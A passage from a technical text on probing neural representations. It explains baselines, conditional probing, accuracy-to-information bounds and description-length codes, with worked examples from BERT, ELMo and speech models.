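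Selectivity is useful for judging a probe, but it does not measure an amount of information. A high control score shows only that the probe could have memorised words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. That property may still belong to the word alone, since a context-free vector that groups nouns together would also make a linear probe selective.

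### The gain over a baseline

To measure what context adds, the baseline must include whatever the word reveals about the real label. Pimentel and colleagues use a *control function* $b$, which turns the representation into the baseline. For example, $b$ might identify the word from its BERT vector and look up its fastText vector. The *gain* is the difference in information:

$$G = I(Z;C) - I(b(Z);C) = H(C \mid b(Z)) - H(C \mid Z)$$

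This equals the conditional mutual information between representation and label, given the baseline. By definition,

$$I(Z;C \mid b(Z)) = H(C \mid b(Z)) - H(C \mid Z, b(Z))$$

Since $b(Z)$ is a function of $Z$, adding it to $Z$ removes no further uncertainty about $C$, and $H(C \mid Z, b(Z)) = H(C \mid Z)$. Substituting this gives $G$, so the true gain is never negative.

The proof requires the baseline to be a function of the representation. For any other baseline $B$, the chain rule for mutual information gives

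$$I(Z;C \mid B) = I(Z;C) - I(B;C) + I(B;C \mid Z)$$

Simple subtraction then leaves out the last term, the information that only the baseline has, and understates what the representation adds.

### Multilingual BERT in eleven languages

Pimentel and colleagues estimated the gain over fastText for part of speech and for dependency labels. All amounts are in bits:

| Language | Training words | Left after BERT | Left after fastText | Gain, part of speech | Gain, dependency labels |
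|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 73,000 | 0.36 | 0.29 | −0.06 | 0.13 |
| Czech | 1,173,000 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.17 |
| English | 204,000 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Finnish | 163,000 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.06 | 0.10 |
| Indonesian | 97,000 | 0.38 | 0.35 | −0.03 | 0.36 |
| Korean | 296,000 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
| Marathi | 3,000 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Tamil | 6,300 | 0.58 | 0.47 | −0.11 | 0.06 |
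| Telugu | 5,100 | 0.42 | 0.42 | −0.00 | 0.23 |
| Turkish | 38,000 | 0.36 | 0.23 | −0.13 | 0.05 |
| Urdu | 109,000 | 0.32 | 0.41 | 0.09 | 0.30 |

(The first three number columns are for part of speech, and some gains differ from the subtraction because of rounding.)

BERT carried more information than fastText about part of speech in only five of the eleven languages, by at most 9% of the label entropy. For dependency labels, which depend more on the sentence, it carried more in all eleven, but the largest gain, for English, was only about 12%. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that multilingual BERT encodes little more syntax than a simple baseline and that part of speech may be a poor label for studying context.

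### Why an estimated gain can be negative

Each probe's cross-entropy exceeds the true remaining uncertainty by some error. Writing $D_Z$ for the error of the probe on the representation and $D_b$ for that of the probe on the baseline, the estimated gain is

$$\hat G = G + D_b - D_Z$$

The estimated gain is negative when the error of the representation's probe exceeds the true gain plus the error of the baseline's probe. The Turkish result of −0.13 bits means that BERT's probe had at least 0.13 bits more error than fastText's, apart from chance variation in the test set. The amount of training data doesn't fully explain the pattern, since Marathi had a positive gain with 3,000 training words and Finnish a negative one with 163,000. Positive estimates can also be too high or too low, because the difference between two lower bounds isn't itself a lower bound.

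The choice of word vectors for the baseline shows how large these errors can be. For English part of speech, the estimated gain was 0.16 bits over fastText, 0.41 over randomly initialized word vectors trained with the probe, and 0.48 over fixed random vectors. All three baselines identify the word, so the true gain should be the same. fastText puts similar words close together, which helps a probe with words it didn't see in training, while fixed random vectors give it no such help.

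As a check, the uncertainty about a word's tag can be estimated by counting the tags each English word receives in the corpus. This gives 0.26 bits, which is probably too low because a word that occurs only once appears unambiguous. The estimate of 0.23 bits with BERT is probably too high, so the true gain from BERT is likely to be at least 0.03 bits.

### Untrained networks and embedding layers

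Comparing a trained network with an untrained one isolates the effect of training. The untrained network has the same architecture but random weights, and it can still mix information from neighbouring words. Since the two networks normally carry the same total information, this baseline makes sense only for usable information.

Comparing a layer with an earlier one measures how much easier the layers in between make the information to extract. For language models, the usual baseline is the embedding layer, which represents each token without context. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, used it to study which words people stress when reading aloud. Their labels have three levels of emphasis, computed from audiobook recordings. Always choosing the most common level is right 48.0% of the time, and choosing each word's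 most common level is right 62.0% of the time. A linear probe on Qwen3.8 27B scored 62.9% on the embedding layer and 66.7% on the best layer, so context accounts for about 4 of the 19 points that the best layer gains over always choosing the most common level.

The baseline needs the same kind of probe as the representation. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis used a recurrent network that reads the whole sentence, it scored 67.8% on Qwen's contextual vectors, 66.5% on its embedding layer and 66.6% on random word vectors. The probe was computing much of the context itself. Comparing this probe on random vectors with a linear probe on Qwen's best layer would have made Qwen seem to contribute nothing.

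They also held the word fixed. For 948 words that speakers stress in some sentences but not others, they measured how well a probe separated each word's stressed occurrences from its unstressed ones. The linear probe had an average AUC of 0.69 on the contextual vectors and 0.52, close to chance, on the embedding layer.

### Conditional probing

Testing the baseline and the representation separately can hide what the representation adds. Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, gives the example of a representation that encodes a word's part of speech only when it differs from the word's usual one. In a sentence that uses "record" both as a noun and as a verb, a probe on the baseline's context-free vectors gets 75% of the words right, and a probe on this representation gets 25%. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the representation's gives −50 points, although the representation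 supplies exactly the information the baseline lacks. A probe on both together gets every word right, a gain of 25 points over the baseline.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, turned this into a general method:

1. Train one probe on the baseline $B$, with zeros in place of the representation.
2. Train another probe of the same kind on $B$ and the representation $Z$ joined into one long vector.
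3. Subtract the second probe's cross-entropy from the first's.

The result estimates *conditional V-information*:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(Z \to C \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid B, Z)$$

Like ordinary V-information, this quantity is never negative with the best predictors if the predictor family can ignore either input. In practice, the longer input vector makes overfitting more likely, so an estimate can still fall below zero.

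The difference between the two methods explains why separate probes undervalue deeper layers. Separate probes estimate $H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid Z)$, which is smaller than the conditional quantity by

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid Z) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(C \mid B, Z)$$

Subtracting a baseline probe's score from the score of a separate probe on a layer can understate what the layer adds to the baseline. The shortfall is the amount of information the baseline would still add to the layer. For example, a deeper layer may make a word's identity harder to extract but its role in the sentence easier to extract. Separate probes penalise the layer for the first change even when the question is only about the second. This can happen even when the baseline is a function of the representation, because a limited probe may be unable to compute that function.

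Hewitt and colleagues applied both methods to ELMo, with linear probes and the embedding layer as the baseline. The results are in bits:

| Label | Layer 1, separate | Layer 2, separate | Layer 1, conditional | Layer 2, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Dependency label | 0.99 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Named entity | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Sentiment | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.13 |

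Conditioning halved the difference between the layers for part of speech, from 0.04 to 0.02 bits. The first layer remained slightly ahead, so the second layer's higher selectivity in the earlier study did not mean that it had more to add. (The small fall for sentiment in layer 1 could not happen with the best predictors, so it must be estimation error.)

Separate probes of RoBERTa's twelve contextual layers suggested that part-of-speech information declines in the later layers. Conditional probing showed that only the part already available in the embedding layer declines, while the contextual part lasts into much deeper layers. Conditioning also reduced the differences between layers for dependency labels, but it did not change the results for named entities or sentiment.

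### Floors and ceilings

A gain can also be small because there was little left to gain. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing each probe score between two reference points. The *floor* is the best score possible from a chosen set of simple inputs, $O$. The *ceiling* is the best score possible from the full input, $X$. Their difference is the *headroom*, and the normalised score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

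$$U = \frac{R^2_Z - \rho^2_O}{\rho^2_X - \rho^2_O}$$

Here $R^2_Z$ is the probe's score on the representation, $\rho^2_O$ is the floor and $\rho^2_X$ is the ceiling. All three are shares of variance explained. Garg uses accuracy instead for categories.

Garg tested the method on small transformers that estimate an effect by combining simulated studies. The models receive each study's result and sampling variance, but they have to infer how much the true effect varies between studies. The probe predicts the studies' combined precision, which depends on both kinds of variation, and the floor uses the sampling variances alone. When the data had much more sampling noise, the share of headroom recovered rose slightly, from 78% to 82%. The probe's $R^2$ fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the ceiling also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, and the floor rose from 0.01 to 0.09. In a version with only linear probes,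 the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31. Without a ceiling, either the drop in $R^2$ or the drop in conditional gain would have suggested that the representation had deteriorated.

Headroom can shrink because the label stops depending on the hidden variable, which raises the floor, or because the input stops revealing that variable, which lowers the ceiling. Here, the lower ceiling accounted for most of the shrinkage.

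Garg then computed floors for four well-known studies of language models, using only surface features of their inputs. One study probed Othello-GPT, a model trained on the moves of the board game Othello, in which players flip each other's discs. The scores for places are $R^2$ and the rest are accuracies:

| What the probe predicts | What the floor uses | Floor | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places in New York City | Letter sequences in the name | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 |
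| Othello squares as black, white or empty | Who placed each disc, ignoring flips | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Othello squares as mine, theirs or empty | The same | 0.81 | 0.99 |
| Truth of Spanish–English translations, after training on number comparisons | Word and letter sequences | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| A user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status | Word and letter sequences | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

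Some claims hold up well against text baselines. Wording cues learned from number comparisons don't help with translations, so the truth probe must be using something else. For places around the world, letter sequences gave an $R^2$ of 0.61, but the published probes explained 63–77% of the remaining variance. The user-attribute probes did no better than a simple text classifier. This doesn't show that the model lacks this information, because the conversations were written to reveal the attributes.

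The floor is sometimes computed with a more powerful predictor than the probe, which puts the probe at a disadvantage. Garg's check on Othello avoided this by using linear predictors throughout. The floor for classifying squares as black, white or empty fell to 0.76, still above the probe's 0.745, and adding the model's vectors to the disc placements did not improve accuracy.

The normalised score becomes unstable when headroom is small. A probe for a user's education had 96% accuracy against a floor of 97%, which gave a score of −0.24. Underestimating the ceiling inflates the score. For most of the language-model studies, Garg could only set the ceiling to its maximum of 1. The ceiling must also match the input the model receives. In the study of emphasis, rerunning the labelling procedure reproduced 91.4% of the labels, but that figure is a reference point for models that receive the recording.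 Two people reading the same text gave a word the same emphasis level only 63.8% of the time, so no text model could come close to 91.4%.

The same idea works in bits and makes BERT's gains look larger. If an English sentence fully determines its labels, the ceiling is the label entropy, and the headroom is the uncertainty fastText leaves. BERT then recovers 0.16 of 0.39 bits (41%) for part of speech and 0.55 of 1.00 bits (55%) for dependency labels. The same gains are 4% and 12% of the whole label entropy.

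### Choosing a baseline from the question

A researcher can choose a baseline by completing the sentence "the representation carries information about this label beyond…" before looking at any scores:

| Question | Baseline |
|---|---|
| Is the estimate more than an artefact of the procedure? | Shuffled labels |
| Could the probe have memorised a label for each word? | Control task |
| Does context add anything to the word? | Word-type vectors or the embedding layer |
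| Did training matter, or only the architecture? | The same network with random weights |
| What did a group of layers make easier to extract? | The layer before them |
| Does the network make the label easier to extract than it was at the start? | The raw input |
| Does the network compute more than surface cues reveal? | Simple features of the input |

The remaining steps are the same for most of these questions:

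1. Use the same examples, probe family and amount of tuning for the baseline and the representation.
2. Train separate probes if the question is whether the representation could replace the baseline. Use conditional probing if the question is what it adds.
3. Estimate a ceiling, or give the label entropy as an upper limit.
4. Report the baseline's score alongside the gain, with a confidence interval computed from the difference on each test example.
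5. If several baselines are defensible, report them in order from weakest to strongest. In the Othello study, a non-linear probe recovered 72% of the headroom above a simple summary of the moves, but only 45% above one that included who placed each disc.

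## What probing accuracy shows and hides

Most probing studies report accuracy. The best accuracy achievable from a representation sets upper and lower bounds on how many bits the representation carries about a label, but does not determine the exact number.

### From accuracy to a range of bits

Let $P_e$ be the error rate of the best possible guess from $Z$, and let $h(P_e)$ be the entropy of a yes/no event with that probability. For a label with $K$ values, *Fano's inequality* limits the uncertainty that can remain:

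$$H(C \mid Z) \le h(P_e) + P_e \log_2 (K-1)$$

The proof in *Quantum information theory* adds a variable $E$, which is 1 if the guess is wrong and 0 if it is right. Someone who has seen $Z$ can learn the label in two stages, by finding out whether the guess was wrong and then finding out the label itself:

$$H(C \mid Z) = H(E \mid Z) + H(C \mid E, Z)$$

The first term is at most $h(P_e)$. For the second term, a correct guess leaves no uncertainty about the label, while a wrong guess leaves $K-1$ possible labels and so at most $\log_2(K-1)$ bits of uncertainty.

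A bound in the other direction gives the least uncertainty that must remain:

$$H(C \mid Z) \ge 2 P_e$$

*Analytical Bounds between Entropy and Error Probability in Binary Classifications* (Hu and Xing, 2012) credits Kovalevskij as possibly the first to derive such a bound, in 1965, and reports that several others did so independently soon afterwards. The proof starts with a single vector $z$ for which the best guess is wrong with probability $e$. If $e$ is at most ½, the entropy of the label is at least $h(e)$, which is at least $2e$ in that range. If $e$ is larger, no label has a probability above $1-e$, so the entropy is at least $\log_2 \frac{1}{1-e}$, which is also more than $2e$. Averaging over all vectors gives the bound.

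For a balanced yes/no label and 90% accuracy, the remaining uncertainty about the label is therefore between 0.2 and 0.469 bits, so the representation carries between 0.531 and 0.8 bits of information about it. Of the two representations compared earlier, the one that is equally reliable for every input carries the minimum, 0.531 bits, while the one that determines the label for 80% of inputs and gives no information about the rest carries the maximum, 0.8 bits.

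With more classes the range is usually wider:

| Label | Best accuracy | Least information (bits) | Most information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced yes/no | 90% | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| 200 equally common species | 90% | 6.41 | 7.44 |
| 200 equally common species | 50% | 2.83 | 6.64 |

In the last row, the maximum occurs when every vector leaves two equally likely species. The minimum occurs when every vector gives one species a probability of 50% and spreads the rest evenly over the other 199.

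A representation can have higher accuracy than another but carry less information. When yes and no are equally likely, a representation that is 90% reliable in every case carries 0.531 bits. One that determines the answer in 60% of cases and gives no information about the others has an accuracy of 80% but carries 0.6 bits.

This range is much narrower if a researcher keeps only the predicted labels. By Hu and Xing's formulas, predictions that are 90% accurate on a balanced yes/no label carry between 0.531 and 0.610 bits about it. They carry the most when all the errors go the same way, for example when a probe recognises every "yes" but mistakes a fifth of the "no" cases for "yes". A representation with 0.8 bits about the label therefore loses at least 0.19 bits when a probe reduces it to such predictions, because they do not show which cases were doubtful.

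Fano's inequality holds for any guess, however poor. A probe's accuracy on new examples therefore guarantees a minimum amount of information, apart from sampling error, even if its probabilities are useless. The bound on the maximum amount of information holds only for the best possible guess, so a badly trained probe's 40% error rate does not prove that at least 0.8 bits of uncertainty remain.

Sason and Verdú (2017), in *Arimoto-Rényi Conditional Entropy and Bayesian M-ary Hypothesis Testing*, treat accuracy and entropy as part of one family of uncertainty measures, indexed by a number $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ the measure is the conditional entropy $H(C \mid Z)$. At $\alpha = \infty$ it is minus the base-2 logarithm of the best possible accuracy, so an accuracy of 90% corresponds to 0.152 bits. The measure never increases with $\alpha$, so the best possible accuracy is at least $2^{-H(C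 \mid Z)}$. For example, if the conditional entropy is 2 bits, the best guess is right at least a quarter of the time.

### Confidence changes the estimate

The information that a researcher estimates from a probe's cross-entropy also depends on how confident the probe is. Suppose a probe gets a balanced yes/no label right 90% of the time and always gives its answer the same probability:

| Probability given to the answer | Cross-entropy (bits) | Estimated information (bits) |
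|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.795 | 0.205 |
| 90% | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 99% | 0.677 | 0.323 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.002 |
| 99.99% | 1.329 | −0.329 |

The answers, and so the accuracy, are the same in every row. Calibration would restore the estimate to 0.531 bits in each case.

Choi, Jung and Watanabe (2023), in *Understanding Probe Behaviors Through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, worked out how far the estimate $\hat I$ can vary at a given accuracy $a$. If the probe never gives the correct label a probability below $\epsilon$, then

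$$H(C) - a\log_2 K - (1-a)\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon} \;<\; \hat I \;<\; H(C) - (1-a)$$

For the balanced label at 90% accuracy, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the estimate can range from −0.56 to 0.90 bits. It can exceed 0.8 bits because the probe's guesses may not be optimal. They think such extremes are unlikely in practice and that accuracy is usually a reasonable substitute for information.

### Accuracy, margin and information in a speech model

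Choi and colleagues probed XLS-R, a speech model with 24 layers and 300 million parameters, for 76 words and 99 phonemes (speech sounds) in recordings from six languages. They compared a linear probe with *fine-tuning*, in which all the layers after the chosen one are trained further and together act as a large probe. For words, fine-tuning gave a higher information estimate than the linear probe at every layer, and a probe with one hidden layer fell in between. But in the earlier layers, fine-tuning was slightly less accurate than the linear probe, so which one did better depended on the measure. This may be because they used the information estimate, not accuracy, to decide when to stop training.

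The linear probe's estimate for words was highest in the middle layers, while the fine-tuned estimates suggested that later layers still held the information in a non-linear form. The peak also depended on the task's difficulty, and gradually disappeared when Choi and colleagues kept only the more common words, which left fewer classes.

They also proposed a third measure, the *margin*, the gap between the scores that a linear probe gives to two classes it separates perfectly. For a balanced yes/no label and a margin of $d$, they proved that the information estimate can come within $e^{-d}$ nats of the truth. A margin of 3 thus limits the error to about 0.07 bits. However, multiplying the probe's weights by ten multiplies the margin by ten without changing the representation, so researchers can use the margin to distinguish between representations only if they limit the size of the weights.

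### Description length

Accuracy also doesn't measure how hard it was for the probe to learn its task. In 2020, Voita and Titov proposed measuring both this difficulty and the quality of the predictions with a single number of bits. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations $z_1, \dots, z_n$, but only Alice has the labels $c_1, \dots, c_n$. Alice wants to send Bob the labels using as few bits as possible.

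If Alice and Bob had already agreed on a trained probe, a label to which the probe gives probability $q$ would take $\log_2 (1/q)$ bits to send, and the whole message would take $n$ times the probe's cross-entropy. But Alice trained the probe on labels that Bob has not seen, so the message must also convey the probe in some way. The message's total length is the *description length* of the labels. Without a probe, Alice could send each label in $\log_2 K$ bits, or an average of $H(C)$ bits if she and Bob both know the label frequencies.

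The *variational code* includes the probe's weights $\theta$ explicitly. Alice and Bob agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights, and training produces a second distribution $\beta$, which describes how precisely each weight needs to be known. The length is

$$L_{\text{var}} = D(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_\theta(c_i \mid z_i)}$$

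The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the probe, and the second is the number needed to describe the labels given the probe. A weight that stays as uncertain as it was under the prior takes no bits. If the prior is a standard bell curve, a weight of 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes 3.3 bits, and one with a standard deviation of 0.01 takes 6.6 bits. Training minimises the total, so it makes a weight more precise only where this saves at least as many bits on the labels as it adds to the probe.

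The *online code*, also called the *prequential code*, avoids sending weights. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's architecture, its random starting weights and the training procedure, and divide the labels into blocks that end at positions $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$. They then proceed as follows:

1. Alice sends the first block at $\log_2 K$ bits per label.
2. Both train the same probe on all the labels sent so far.
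3. Alice uses that probe to encode the next block.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until Bob has all the labels.

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{s=1}^{S-1}\; \sum_{i=t_s+1}^{t_{s+1}} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_{\theta_s}(c_i \mid z_i)}$$

Here $\theta_s$ are the weights after training on the first $t_s$ labels. Voita and Titov ended their first block at 0.1% of the data and roughly doubled the end point each time until they reached 100%, so each measurement required training ten probes.

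Take 1,000 balanced yes/no labels, with blocks that end at 125, 250, 500 and 1,000. Two representations allow the same final loss, but the probe learns faster from A than from B:

| Labels sent | Loss per label, A | Cost, A (bits) | Loss per label, B | Cost, B (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–125 | 1.00 | 125 | 1.00 | 125 |
| 126–250 | 0.80 | 100 | 1.00 | 125 |
| 251–500 | 0.60 | 150 | 0.90 | 225 |
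| 501–1,000 | 0.50 | 250 | 0.50 | 250 |
| Total | | 625 | | 725 |

The last probes predict equally well, but the code for B is 100 bits longer because its early probes were worse.

No code can have an expected length below $nH(C \mid Z)$, so the expected saving compared with encoding the labels by their frequencies is at most $n$ times the mutual information. The length of the online code is approximately the area, from 0 to $n$, under the probe's learning curve, which plots its loss on new examples against the number of training examples.

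The online and variational codes are related through Bayesian probability. If the probe is a Bayesian agent and every block contains one label, the product of the probabilities it assigns to successive labels is the probability it assigned to the whole list in advance, which statisticians call the *evidence*. The online code length is then minus the logarithm of the evidence, and the variational code with the same prior can match this length but cannot be shorter. Summed over all dataset sizes from 0 to $n-1$, Bayesian mutual information, the learning-curve measure of Pimentel and Cotterell, equals the expected number of bits that the representation saves.

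### What description length showed about ELMo

Voita and Titov tested their method on ELMo, the 2018 language model, using control tasks that give each word a random part-of-speech tag. They trained a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on about 950,000 words. Sending the tags without a probe would have taken about 5,200 kilobits.

| Layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Variational code, real / random (kilobits) | Online code, real / random (kilobits) |
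|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no context) | 93.7% / 96.3% | 163 / 267 | 173 / 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% / 91.9% | 85 / 470 | 96 / 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% / 89.4% | 103 / 612 | 115 / 717 |

At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but the code for the random tags was more than 60% longer. Voita and Titov concluded that accuracy is misleading here, but it would be fairer to say that accuracy and code length measure different things. The probe can be more accurate on the random tags because layer 0 identifies each word, which determines its random tag but not always its real one. Their code is longer because the probe has to memorise an arbitrary tag for each word, whereas real tags follow patterns that it can learn more easily.

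The variational method also removes probe units that add more to the description length than they take away. At layer 0, it kept 33 and 49 units in the probe's two hidden layers for the real tags, and 214 and 137 for the random tags.

They then repeated the experiment with ten probes, which had one or two hidden layers of 50 to 1,000 units. At layer 0, accuracy was higher on the real tags for the two smallest probes and higher on the random tags for the other eight. The real tags had the shorter code with every probe, with variational code lengths of 159 to 163 kilobits, compared with 254 to 336 for the random tags. Whether layer 1 or layer 2 had higher accuracy depended on the random starting weights, but their code lengths stayed clearly apart. Code lengths for the random tags were less stable, with the online code at layer 1 ranging from 477 to 790 kilobits depending on the probe.

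In a second set of experiments, they compared ELMo with a version whose weights above layer 0 were random. The results for layer 1, with online codes in kilobits, were:

| Label | Accuracy, trained / untrained | Code from layer 0 | Code, untrained | Code, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.8% / 95.7% | 462 | 294 | 192 |
| Phrase type | 86.4% / 77.6% | 1,149 | 1,081 | 570 |
| Dependency label | 94.0% / 90.3% | 175 | 106 | 74 |
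| Named entity | 95.0% / 93.5% | 40 | 35 | 27 |
| Semantic role | 91.9% / 84.4% | 381 | 365 | 212 |
| Same referent or not | 92.9% / 90.7% | 60 | 65 | 51 |
| Relation between two nouns | 75.2% / 69.1% | 15.9 | 11.8 | 8.8 |

For part of speech, accuracies only two points apart correspond to code lengths that differ by half. The table also shows that an untrained network saved 168 kilobits on part of speech compared with layer 0, while the trained network saved 270. For phrase types, the untrained network saved only 68 kilobits and the trained network saved 579, so training mattered far more there.

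Voita and Titov stress that the two codes gave similar results, although Blier and Ollivier had found in 2018 that variational codes did much worse than online ones on image data. But for deciding whether two expressions have the same referent, the variational code from layer 2 was slightly shorter for the untrained network (54.3 kilobits) than for the trained one (56.8), while the online code was shorter for the trained network. The two codes also ranked layers 1 and 2 differently for named entities and for relations, though the differences were small.

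### Objections and alternatives

The main objection is that the ranking of representations can change with the size of the dataset. In *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) give an example in which the label records whether a secret selection of $d$ input bits contains an odd number of 1s. They compare two representations, a noisy copy of the label and the raw input. With few examples, the noisy copy gives better accuracy and a shorter code. With somewhat more than $d$ examples, a probe that solves linear equations can identify the selected bits and predict every label from the raw input, so the raw input eventually gives the shorter code.

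In ELMo, which layer has the shortest code for part of speech depends on the size of the dataset. With 461 words, layer 0 had the shortest code, 12% shorter than layer 1's. With 474,838 words, layer 0's code was 76% longer than layer 1's. Total code length also grows without limit as the dataset grows if the representation leaves any uncertainty about the label, so code lengths from datasets of different sizes are not comparable.

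Their alternative is to fix a target loss $\varepsilon$ and measure how much it costs to reach it. If $L(i)$ is the expected loss after training on $i$ examples, the *surplus description length* is

$$\text{SDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty} \max\big(0,\; L(i) - \varepsilon\big)$$

A simpler version, *ε sample complexity*, is the number of examples the probe needs to reach the target. To reach a target of 0.1 nats per word, the probe needed about 238,000 words with ELMo's layer 1 and about 475,000 with layer 2, and it never reached the target with layer 0. On a small dataset, both measures give only a lower limit, which tells the researcher that it is too early to choose a representation. The researcher also has to choose the target, and Whitney and colleagues suggest using the loss of a large model trained on the raw inputs.

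Online code length also depends on how a researcher divides and orders the data. If Alice sent the earlier example's 1,000 labels in two blocks of 500, the code for representation A would take 750 bits instead of 625. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, recommend using the same order for every comparison, or averaging over several orders. They also point out that the result depends on the training algorithm. A higher learning rate, for instance, may give a better final model but worse early predictions. The variational code depends on the prior and the chosen form of $\beta$.

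In *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues (2021) pair each representation with the probe and prior that give it the highest evidence, which amounts to choosing the shortest Bayesian code. This makes the comparison between representations less dependent on an arbitrary choice of probe, although the researcher still decides which probes are candidates. On 28 tasks, random representations never did better than pretrained ones. A linear probe was enough for random representations, while BERT sometimes did better with a non-linear one. For some grammatical tasks, fastText had higher evidence than BERT.

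Voita and Titov subtracted the final probe's total loss on the same labels from the online code length and interpreted the difference as the part of the code that describes the probe. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) supported this interpretation in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* by proving that if a model fits its training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is an upper limit on the bits needed to describe its trained weights. For image classifiers, the difference also had a correlation above 0.9 with the generalisation error.

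Donoway and colleagues subtract the final model's loss on new examples instead, and call the result *excess description length*. This measure includes only what helps with new examples, whereas Yang and colleagues' measure also includes memorised labels. Suppose each of 1,000 balanced yes/no labels is a separate coin toss. The online code then takes at least about 1,000 bits. A probe that has memorised all the labels has no loss on them, so Yang and colleagues' difference is also about 1,000 bits. On new examples, its loss is still at least 1 bit per label, so the excess description length is about zero.

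### Recent uses

Donoway and colleagues developed their measure to distinguish fine-tuning that brings out an ability a language model already had from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. Both can produce the same accuracy, but bringing out an existing ability should take less information than teaching a new one.

Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, applied the online code to explanations instead of hidden layers. They gave five language models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training, and used several methods to score how much each word of the passage influenced the answer. They then measured how many bits it takes to send the label "answered from the passage" or "answered from memory" to someone who has the five highest scores. They also reported normalised mutual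 information, which gave similar results, but they considered it prone to overfitting because it doesn't penalise complexity. The best method here, which removes one word at a time, typically eliminated about 20% of the uncertainty about the label, while two widely used methods eliminated about 9%.

*Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026) uses description length to probe Chronos, a time-series model. The study keeps updating a single probe, mixing older examples into each new batch, instead of training a new probe for each block. This saves computation, but the code length then also depends on how well the updates preserve what the probe learned earlier. As a control, the study replaces the true labels with random ones, which a probe should not be able to compress.

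### When accuracy is enough

Whitney and colleagues accept that accuracy can be the right measure if only a fixed amount of labelled data will ever be available.

Accuracy can also show which of two representations carries more information about a label, if the difference in accuracy is large enough. On a balanced yes/no label, a representation with 90% accuracy carries at least 0.531 bits. One whose best possible accuracy is 76% carries at most 0.52 bits, so it must carry less. If its best possible accuracy were 80%, it could carry up to 0.6 bits, and either representation might carry more. The comparison assumes that the lower-scoring probe is close to the best possible one, since a better probe might close the gap.

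Accuracy should be reported with a measurement in bits when differences are small and near 100%, when labels are rare, when there are many classes, or when someone acts on the probe's confidence. Suppose a hospital uses a probe to sort scans and sends the doubtful ones to a doctor. The representation that settles 80% of cases and the one that is 90% reliable for every scan give the same accuracy. With the first, the probe could sort 80% of the scans without error and send the rest to the doctor, but with the second it would have no way to tell which scans to send.

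## Separating task content from concept content

A bird classifier may recognise gulls by their wings and beaks or by the sea behind them. A concept probe can predict wing colour from the classifier's vectors equally well in both cases, so even 99% probe accuracy does not show how much information about the species the vectors contain beyond the named concepts.

Conditional mutual information, $I(Z;Y \mid C)$, measures the information that a representation $Z$ carries about the task label $Y$ beyond what the concepts $C$ already provide. Suppose four species are equally common and two of them have red wings. Identifying the species takes 2 bits, and wing colour supplies 1 of them. A vector that identifies the species adds the other bit, while a vector that reveals only wing colour adds nothing. A probe for wing colour doesn't detect this difference, because it is right every time with either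 vector. Conditional probing can estimate the added information, with the true concept labels as the baseline and the species as the label to predict.

Conditional mutual information is uninformative when the named concepts together determine the task label, as the attributes in CUB almost do. $H(Y \mid C)$ is then zero, so the measure is zero whatever the vector contains. But the part of the network that should represent only wing colour may still identify the species by itself. To detect that, researchers have to compare each learned concept with its true label.

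### Concept bottleneck models

These comparisons are easiest in a *concept bottleneck model*. Its encoder computes a number, the *activation*, for each named concept, and its final classifier, the *head*, predicts the task label from the activations alone. A user can see which concepts led to a prediction and can correct a wrong activation. Researchers call this correction an *intervention*. In an example from Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, a model might change its answer from "crow" to "raven" after a user changes the size concept for a black bird with a black beak from medium to large.

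There are three common versions:

- In a *hard* model, developers train the encoder and the head separately on the true concept labels, and round each activation to 0 or 1.
- In a *soft* model, they train both parts together, and the activations are probabilities.
- In a *logit* model, they also train both parts together, but the head receives the raw scores from which the probabilities would be computed, so an activation can be any real number.

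Joint training minimises $\lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{concept}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$, where $\lambda$ sets how much errors on the concepts count compared with errors on the task.

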